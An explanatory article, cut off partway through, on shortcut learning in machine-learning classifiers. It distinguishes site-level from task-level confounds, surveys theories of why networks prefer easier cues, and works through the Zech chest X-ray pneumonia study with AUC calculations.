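# Shortcut learning from confounds in classifiers, at the level of the site and of the task

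## What is a shortcut, and what makes a cue a confound?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to get right answers from cues that merely accompany those answers. It mostly concerns classifiers, which are trained models that assign an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, to one of a set of labels. A classifier of farm animals should output "cow" because of the animal's shape, head and coat. But most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model that responds to the grass will get most of them right.

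The example comes from a figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, a paper on wildlife cameras by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels described the water and the shore and included no animal. For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". A network may also make the opposite error and label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, according to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020).

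The effect varies more between classes than three photographs can show. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, took 50 pictures from each of 33 object classes and used an image-editing model to place each object against 20 different backgrounds. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, lost 23.78 percentage points of accuracy on average, but some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. On ordinary photographs, the background accounted for only 9.1% of CLIP's errors, against 46.6% for confusions between look-alike classes. That low share is only limited reassurance, because the background in ordinary photographs mostly matches the object, so a model that relies on it is seldom wrong.

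### Why a held-out test misses the shortcut

Developers usually collect labelled examples and split them at random into a larger training set and a held-out test set. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs match the training labels as closely as it can make them. The test set plays no part in this adjustment, so developers use accuracy on it to estimate how the model will do on new cases. This catches overfitting, where a model has only memorised its training examples, but it does not catch a shortcut.

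Suppose a collection holds 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A random fifth held out for testing will have roughly the same proportions, so the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" will score about 95% on it while using no information about the animals. The same rule would score zero on photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass.

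Geirhos and colleagues made the same point with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons, and placed every star in the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on held-out drawings with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned position. The network could also have passed the held-out test by using shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. More drawings from the same source, however many, could not have distinguished between these three rules.

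Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. They sort the possible rules in steps. Only some rules fit the training set, and of these, the overfitted ones fail on held-out data from the same source. Among the rules that remain, the intended rule keeps working when conditions change, while the shortcuts fail.

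The weak point here is the word "intended", because nothing in the drawings makes shape the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice depends on the observer. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers on "spurious correlations", a common name for the same problem, and finds that they define the term in different ways. In 44% of the papers a correlation counted as spurious because it does not generalise, in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it does harm and in 18% because a human would not use it, with some papers giving several reasons. Only 12 papers, or 4%, relied on the causal meaning that the term has in statistics. Bell and Wang add that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so a definition based on failure under changed conditions has to specify those conditions.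 For a medical classifier, the natural choice is the hospitals and patients its makers intend it for.

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define shortcuts relative to the intended task. Some input features are relevant to solving the task as intended. A correlation between any other input feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Their taxonomy sorts spurious correlations by origin. Some are world-induced and exist before anyone takes a picture. For example, waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so the background correlates with the label. Others are sampling-induced and come from how people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The taxonomy also covers methods for detecting shortcuts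 (comparing performance, altering inputs, examining explanations of the output, and causal analysis) and groups interventions by whether they apply to the dataset, to the model or at prediction time.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no agreement on a formal definition. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tie the term "spurious" to attributes that do not predict the label and that occur under more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a cue can match the label perfectly in the data and still be spurious. They seem right, since grass would not be part of a cow even if every cow in the data stood on it.

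### Confounders and confounds

Many machine-learning papers would call the grass a confounder, but an epidemiologist would not. *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele* (Ikram, 2019) defines a confounder, in simple terms, as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. For example, people who carry a lighter get lung cancer more often than people who do not, because smoking leads to both, so smoking is the confounder. In the looser machine-learning usage, the confounder would be the lighter, because a classifier could detect it in a photograph and use it to predict the cancer.

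Even the strict sense of "confounder" has been hard to define. The traditional definition covered any variable that precedes the exposure, is associated with it, and is also associated with the outcome among people with the same exposure. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this definition fails because adjusting for some variables that meet it introduces bias instead of removing it. Practitioners take for granted that adjusting for all confounders removes the confounding, and that each confounder helps to remove or reduce it in some setting. VanderWeele and Shpitser examined six candidate definitions, and only one had both properties.

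Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning. "Confound" can then have a looser meaning. A confound is a property, other than the intended signal, that can be read from the input and is associated with the label in the data. The intended signal is the features that the designers want the classifier to use, such as signs of disease in the lung.

A confound does harm under two conditions. First, the model must be able to detect it in the input. A patient's insurance number may predict the diagnosis, but it cannot mislead an X-ray classifier if it leaves no trace in the X-ray. The trace need not be visible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts see no sign of it. Second, the cue must correlate with the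 label in the training data without being guaranteed to do so in use. Bell and Wang give an example that does not meet this second condition and is therefore harmless. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, but their correlation is stable enough that a model could predict tides from brightness reasonably well.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the second condition into mathematics. Let *y* be the label, *c* the core feature and *s* the spurious one. In terms of probabilities, the condition is:

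- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*)
- in use, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*)

During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in use it carries none. This test for dangerous cues is a little too strict. In the stars-and-moons drawings, shape completely determines the label, so position adds no information and the first line fails, but the network still relied on position. A cue need only predict the label when taken alone, P(*y* | *s*) ≠ P(*y*), which is in effect how *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation. *UNMASK* also separates this property of the data from the behaviour of the model, which may rely on only a few of the available cues. A confound becomes a shortcut only if the classifier uses it.

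Some use of context may be tolerable even then, since people use context too. *Spawrious* (2023) sets the limit where the cue triggers the label with no object present. By that standard, a classifier that labels the hillside without sheep as "sheep" relies too much on context.

### Cues from the site and cues from the task

Both conditions hold in a pneumonia study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Prevalence, the share of cases labelled positive, was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, so the hospital was correlated with the label. The hospital could also be identified from the image. A network trained to name the source of an X-ray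 was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

When disease rates differ between hospitals, a classifier can beat chance using only the hospital each patient came from. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.0. Suppose two hospitals have ten patients each, with eight sick in the first and two in the second, and a rule gives everyone in the first hospital a high score and everyone in the second a low one. The ten sick and ten healthy patients form 100 pairs. In 64 pairs, the sick patient is in the first hospital and the healthy one is in the second, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 32 pairs, both patients are in the same hospital and tie, which adds 16. The rule ranks the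 remaining four pairs incorrectly. Its AUC is therefore 0.80, without any information from the patients' lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked real X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH by hospital prevalence alone, the AUC was 0.861.

At a third hospital the same rule would give every patient the same score, and its AUC would be 0.5. This is why researchers distinguish an internal test, on unseen cases from the training sources, from an external test, on cases from a source that contributed nothing to training. The pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an internal AUC of 0.931 and an external AUC of 0.815 in Indiana. The external figure is imprecise because Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, and its 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Such a drop also doesn't prove a shortcut by itself. Curators labelled the Indiana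 images by hand and software labelled the others, so "pneumonia" may have meant slightly different things in the two tests. Wildlife cameras give a cleaner comparison, because one team labelled the pictures for both tests and the overall mix of species was similar. Beery and colleagues found an error rate of 19.06% on new pictures from the training locations and 41.04% on pictures from other locations.

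The hospital of origin is a site-level confound. Such a confound reveals where, when or with what equipment a sample was recorded, or which collection it came from, and it predicts the label because sources differ in their mix of labels. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans, "site" covers the scanner, the scan settings and the people each centre recruited. A site can also be smaller than a hospital, since the networks of Zech and colleagues could distinguish departments within Mount Sinai.

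A task-level confound accompanies the label within each source because of how the condition arises or how people select, treat or label it. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined test images in which 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The drain results from the disease and causes neither the disease nor its diagnosis, so epidemiologists would not call it a confounder.

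### Other ways of sorting the cues

The terms "site-level" and "task-level" have no standard meaning, and other papers classify shortcuts differently. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists signs of treatment, diagnosis notes and signs of related diseases, all of which are task-level cues. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) divides cues by appearance into local ones, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray, and global ones, such as a faint distortion from a camera lens. Both kinds could reveal the site. For language models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) distinguishes "instinctive" shortcuts, which come from training, from "acquired" ones, which come from the worked examples in a prompt.

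The scheme closest to the site/task split comes from Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, who divide confounders in medical images into environment-level and patient-level ones. This sounds like site and task under other names, but the two divisions cross:

| Cue | Level in Juodelyte and colleagues | Site or task |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner brand | Environment | Site |
| Chest tube | Environment | Task |
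| Patient's age | Patient | Task, and site where hospitals serve different age groups |

Juodelyte and colleagues sort cues by what they physically are, either traits of the patient or things that equipment and treatment add to the image. The site/task split sorts cues by why they are associated with the label. A cue such as age can be associated with the label for both reasons. Many diseases are more common in older people at every hospital, but in the pneumonia study the average patient was also 63.2 years old at Mount Sinai and 46.9 at the NIH, so signs of age in an X-ray gave some information about where it came from.

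*Source Matters* planted cues in images and measured how much they harmed performance, so the physical division suited its purpose. In one experiment, the researchers added a small tag to a growing share of the CT images that showed lung lesions, then tested on images where only the healthy ones had the tag. For a model first trained on everyday photographs, the AUC fell from 0.84 with no tags in training to 0.02 with tags on every positive image, which means that when it compared a healthy image with one showing lesions, it nearly always ranked the healthy one as more likely to have them. An experimenter can plant a tag knowing only what it looks like, but deciding whether X-rays from another hospital would expose a cue requires knowing why the cue went with the label.

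## Why do classifiers prefer the easier cue?

In the invented collection of cows and camels, the background matched the label 95% of the time, and the animal's shape would have matched it every time. A classifier that chose its cues by accuracy alone would learn shape, but networks often learn the background. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this using two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. A model can learn to rely on a highly available feature even when another feature is more predictive.

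### Two features under separate control

In real photographs the two properties are mixed together, so Hermann and colleagues built artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve centred above zero for positive cases and from its mirror image below zero for negative cases, so its sign usually matches the label. Moving the two curves further apart raises the number's predictivity. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut matched it 90% of the time or less.

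The researchers varied a feature's availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies the feature by a scale factor before spreading it over 100 inputs, to represent one that varies over a wide range or appears in many places. Nesting first passes the feature through the layers of a random network, so the classifier has to undo more steps to recover it.

The shortcut carries some information, so a good classifier should use it to some extent. To measure whether a trained network relies on it too much, Hermann and colleagues fitted the statistically optimal classifier to the same data and ran both classifiers on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They scored each classifier by how much more closely its decisions followed the sign of the shortcut than the sign of the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score. It ranges from −1 to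 1, and zero means that the network relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear networks of the same shape. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. When the scales were equal, networks relied more on the less nested feature, which took fewer steps to recover.

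Object size had a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. The circle was the shortcut and covered between one and five times as many pixels as the square. When the two colours predicted the label equally well, the network's bias toward the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured it even if its colour was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, enlarging the bird or blanking out parts of the scene made the network rely more on the bird.

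### The first steps of training

Logistic regression, one of the simplest trained classifiers, shows how scale influences a classifier. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of error that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

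Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 and, for each label, the shortcut *z*ₛ and the core feature *z*꜀ vary independently around their means with a standard deviation of 1. A shortcut with predictivity 0.85 has means of ±1.036, and a core feature with predictivity 0.90 has means of ±1.282. The model's inputs are 4*z*ₛ and *z*꜀, so the shortcut's scale is four times the core feature's.

With both weights at zero, the model gives every case a probability of one half, so all cases count equally in the first step. That step moves each weight in proportion to the average of *y* times the input. For a step size η, the new weights are:

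- shortcut: (η/2) × 4 × 1.036
- core feature: (η/2) × 1 × 1.282

The scale enters a second time when the weight multiplies the input, so the output after one step is:

(η/2) × (16 × 1.036 *z*ₛ + 1 × 1.282 *z*꜀)

The shortcut's contribution therefore initially grows about 13 times as fast as the core feature's, although the core feature is the better predictor. At this point the classifier is 87.1% accurate, barely better than the shortcut alone. If the shortcut's link to the label reversed, accuracy would drop to 17.5%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that spurious features have a similar early lead in very wide networks, under a common approximation.

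Further training corrects the imbalance. The cases that the shortcut gets wrong now have the largest errors, so they have the most influence on the next steps and push the core weight up. The loss in logistic regression is bowl-shaped, and for these data its single lowest point is the optimal classifier, with output 2.07 *z*ₛ + 2.56 *z*꜀. The scale of 4 affects how long training takes to reach that point, but not where the point is. Even the optimal classifier is fragile, since its accuracy falls from 95.0% to 63.5% when the shortcut is reversed, while a model using only the core feature would stay at 90%.

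Scale matters again if developers penalise large weights, a common precaution against overfitting. At the lowest point, the core weight is 2.56 and the shortcut weight only 0.52, because the shortcut's input is already four times as large. A penalty on squared weights is therefore about 24 times as large for the core feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed such a penalty in linear regression, with a label that depends only on the core feature. On average, the fitted model learns no spurious correlation without the penalty, but does learn one with it. They also proved that the penalty giving the lowest error on data from the training source lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. A developer who tunes the penalty on an internal test will therefore tend to choose a model that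 relies to some extent on the spurious feature.

### Why a nonlinear network may not recover

The training loss of a network with nonlinear layers has no single lowest point. Hermann and colleagues analysed how linear and nonlinear networks differ with a kernel approximation, in which a very wide network predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples. The rule for comparing inputs determines a few basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the prediction is a mixture of them. A linear network has only one such pattern. Rescaling a feature changes the strength of that pattern but cannot change the mixture, so by their measure the network is equally sensitive to the shortcut and the core feature. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, have two patterns, and rescaling a feature changes the mixture. The network is then more sensitive to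 the feature with the larger product of scale and mean. In the worked example, that product is 4 × 1.036 = 4.14 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature.

This argument gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It assumes that the cases of each class lie close together, and it replaces the ReLU comparison rule with a simpler curve. The linear network is also neutral only in a limited sense. Its one pattern weights each feature by the square of the scale times the mean, which gives the same 13-to-1 tilt as the first step of logistic regression. The experiments are better evidence that linear models end up close to the optimum.

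LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the training of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer from start to finish. In their data, the label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Neither input alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most cases. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and that the shortcut's influence grows exponentially. Once the network is confident about the cases that fit the shortcut, those cases add little to further learning, and learning of the core rule, which combines the first two inputs, stalls. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the cases that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions, even when there is enough data to learn the core rule if the shortcut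 were absent.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more exceptions, some hidden units learned the core rule later in training, but others kept the shortcut.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues had already named this kind of stalling "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a theory of training with cross-entropy. Under this loss, each case influences the next training step in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. That probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.01 once the model is 99% sure of the right answer. If one feature alone makes the model that sure, the case has only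 a fiftieth of its original influence on the learning of any other feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues formally define starvation as occurring when strengthening one feature reduces the trained model's response to another. They illustrate it with two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were shifted slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and the usual remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

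### Rival explanations

A different explanation is that networks prefer features that need a simpler decision boundary. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. They trained networks on data with one feature that needed a single straight piece and many others that needed several. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature, and scrambling all the others changed nothing. This held even when the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and each complex one was always right, so accuracy on ordinary test data was about five percentage points lower than it could have been. With the simple feature removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

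They found the same pattern in images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Several standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when it is no simpler than the core feature. They studied linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature completely determines the label. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, long training moves it towards the maximum-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that keep every case at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. In real image data, they found that separating more cases takes larger weights. The few exceptions to the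 shortcut therefore need much smaller weights on the core feature than the whole dataset would, an imbalance they call a geometric skew. As a result, the solution with the smallest weights uses the shortcut for the majority and adds just enough of the core feature to classify the exceptions correctly.

Their other mechanism, the statistical skew, comes only from how often the shortcut matches the label. If it matches in a share *p* of cases, the first training step changes the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, which is 0.9 when *p* is 0.95. Later steps correct this, but they shrink along with the loss, and the shortcut's relative contribution falls only as 1/ln *t* after *t* units of training time. Halving that contribution can therefore mean training for a million steps instead of a thousand. To isolate this effect, the researchers copied the images that fitted the shortcut until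 they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks then relied more on the shortcut, even though copying images leaves the geometry unchanged.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied how model size affects reliance on shortcuts. An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training case. It can follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, which takes less memorising than following a noisier core feature. The researchers trained models to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blonde hair was correlated with being female, and gave rare groups extra weight. The smallest model had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group, while the largest models exceeded 60%. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on that group. Model size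 therefore better explains why reweighting fails in large models than why shortcuts arise.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that shortcut learning does not require an excessively large model either. They trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 cases. One input always gave the correct label, another was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and had ten times the scale, and the other 298 were noise. The model classified every training case correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Because the shortcut had a large scale, the model could use it with a small weight, and it could use the noise inputs to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues attribute the result to cross-entropy's tendency to favour the maximum-margin solution,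 and propose losses that favour equal margins for all cases.

The accounts differ most usefully in what each expects to reduce reliance on a shortcut:

| Account | Reliance should fall when |
|---|---|
| Simplicity bias (Shah and colleagues) | the core feature needs no more complex a boundary than the shortcut |
| Gradient starvation (Pezeshki and colleagues) | training keeps one feature from making the model too confident |
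| Geometric skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset |
| Statistical skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | exceptions are more common, or training is far longer |
| Overparameterisation (Sagawa and colleagues) | exceptions get extra weight and the model is too small to memorise them |
| Margin preference (Puli and colleagues) | the loss favours equal margins |

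Some of the conflicts come from differences in the data. Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, while Puli and colleagues found a severe bias in one. In Hermann and colleagues' data, both features overlapped between the classes, so some errors always remained and kept moving the model towards the optimum. In Puli and colleagues' data, many solutions brought the loss almost to zero, and the scale of the shortcut helped determine which one the model learned.

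The conflict over margins is harder to settle. Shah and colleagues built data on which a large margin required using every feature, but their networks used a single feature and reached only a small margin. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for large margins, which theory establishes most clearly for linear models. But the losses that Puli and colleagues designed reduced shortcut learning in deep networks on image and text tasks. This supports their account only weakly, because a loss that discourages very confident outputs should also reduce gradient starvation. Gradient starvation, at least in its cross-entropy form, cannot be the whole explanation either, because Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error and still found a bias. Nagarajan and colleagues concluded that no single mechanism accounts for every failure, and the later results are consistent with that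 view.

### The amount of data and the size of the batch

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule and corrections for the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the rule for shape takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the rule for grass. If grass is right 95% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, so the shape rule gives the shorter description after about 35,000 photographs. More data should therefore help a classifier move past a simple shortcut, if the data contain exceptions to it. Kasetty and colleagues also predict that a small dataset can keep a model from learning a complex but unreliable cue. Networks followed the predicted sequence on their partly synthetic benchmark.

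How training samples the data may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* concludes that computing each step from the full dataset favours the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches favours the core feature. In its experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias and random noise in the images increased it. The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not assume this, and in their proof, training with random batches still favours the shortcut. The two results are compatible because the proof uses large batches and extremely rare exceptions to the shortcut, but small batches look like unreliable protection.

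*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and on clean data and found that the damage was spread through the whole network, so there is no single layer to repair. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers by losing the core one.

### A scanner's signature and a small lesion

Scanners differ in brightness, sharpness and noise, and these differences affect most regions of an image. A small lesion might cover 400 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 0.8% of it. The scanner's signature then covers about 125 times the area of the lesion, whereas the circle in the ResNet-18 experiment covered at most five times the area of the square.

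Even a faint signature can grow faster than a lesion. In the logistic regression example, a feature's early growth depended on the square of its scale, and growth adds up over all the pixels that carry the feature. For a lesion with a contrast of 1 on 400 pixels, the squared contrasts add up to 400. For a signature with a tenth of that contrast on all 50,176 pixels, they add up to about 502, so the signature would grow faster if both were equally predictive. This is only a rough guide to image networks, which apply the same filters everywhere, and Hermann and colleagues did not test medical scans. The sum also leaves out differences in how hard the features are to recognise. A lesion changes position and shape from patient to patient and can resemble a blood vessel or a rib, so a network needs more processing steps to recognise it than to register a shift in overall brightness.

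If every scanner recorded the same mix of sick and healthy patients, the average product of label and scanner signature would be zero, and the first step of training would give the signature no weight, whatever its scale.

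## How does the place of acquisition become a shortcut?

Hospitals rarely see the same mix of patients. In the pneumonia study, positive X-rays were roughly 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH or in Indiana. In the journal version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech and colleagues suggest two causes. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images was also more liberal, counting pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility. A network that can recognise the hospital can use the difference in rates to predict pneumonia, whatever its cause.

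### Traces of the hospital in the image

The network identified the source of nearly every Mount Sinai and NIH image, and of 95.6% of those from Indiana. To find which parts of an image revealed the hospital, the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most, because technicians place a small metal letter there to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the letter would not have hidden the hospital, because the network could also identify it from many other regions. However, the count somewhat overstates how much of the image reveals the hospital, because the network mixes neighbouring pixels at every layer, so each region also carries information from its surroundings.

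Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 cases. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted brightness and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

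### What the hospital alone is worth

Two numbers determine the AUC of a rule that ranks patients only by hospital. Let *t* be the share of positive cases that come from the high-prevalence hospital, and *f* the share of negative cases that do. These are the rule's true positive rate and false positive rate. For a random pair of one positive and one negative case, there are two ways to earn credit:

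- the positive case scores higher, with probability *t*(1 − *f*)
- the two cases tie, with probability *tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*), and a tie counts half

Adding the first probability to half of the second gives:

AUC = (1 + *t* − *f*)/2

The pooled test set held 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the overall prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2%, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images would be positive, so Mount Sinai's share of the positives is *t* = 2,869/3,134 = 0.915. About 5,519 and 21,797 would be negative, so its share of the negatives is *f* = 5,519/27,316 = 0.202. The AUC is then (1 + 0.915 − 0.202)/2, or about 0.857, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured. The small difference probably arises because prevalence in the test set differed slightly from prevalence in the whole collection. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity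 reported for Mount Sinai's test images imply that about 35.8% were positive, and with that figure the formula gives 0.860.

The trained networks show how much this matters. Each was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network that had first learned from everyday photographs. These are their AUCs on the different test sets:

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
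| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals was hardly better at Mount Sinai than the network trained only there, and slightly worse at the NIH than the network trained only there, yet its AUC on the pooled images was far higher. About three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test compare patients from different hospitals, and the AUCs in the table imply that the jointly trained network ordered about 98% of those pairs correctly. The network trained only at Mount Sinai, which was not exposed to the low rate of pneumonia among NIH patients, ordered about 89% correctly. A network that always ranked Mount Sinai's images above the NIH's would also get about 98%. Nearly all of the jointly trained network's advantage came from comparisons between hospitals, although the match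 does not prove that it ranked every image this way.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore mainly reflects an inflated internal result. It does not show that pooling made the network worse. The jointly trained network did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network, although with 39 positive cases the difference may be due to chance. A hospital that trusted the internal result would still have seen many more false positives than it expected. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the negative images in the pooled test and 77% of those in Indiana.

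### Varying the prevalence

To test whether prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts from the same two hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from the NIH, an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5% and equal prevalence in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. In the table below, the hospital-only column comes from the formula above, and the last two columns show the results of networks trained on each cohort.

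| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal, the internal and external results were nearly the same. As the prevalences moved apart, in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. A developer choosing among these five networks on internal data would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

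The rise in the internal AUC is well established. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because the 95% interval for the worst network (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps that for the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819). Changing the prevalence also changed where the pneumonia cases came from. In the two extreme cohorts, 990 of the 1,000 cases came from one hospital, so the network was trained on less varied examples of pneumonia. This may account for some of the fall in Indiana, but it cannot explain the rise in the internal AUC.

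### When each class has its own source

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several widely cited projects trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. In such data *t* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the hospital-only formula gives an AUC of 1.0. A network can separate infected from uninfected patients using any consistent difference between the collections, however trivial.

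DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this situation with two datasets. The first took its COVID-19 cases from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and its negative cases from the NIH's 112,120 images. The second was meant to be fairer, with both classes from Spain's Valencia region. Its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital, and its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the same regional system and were taken later. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

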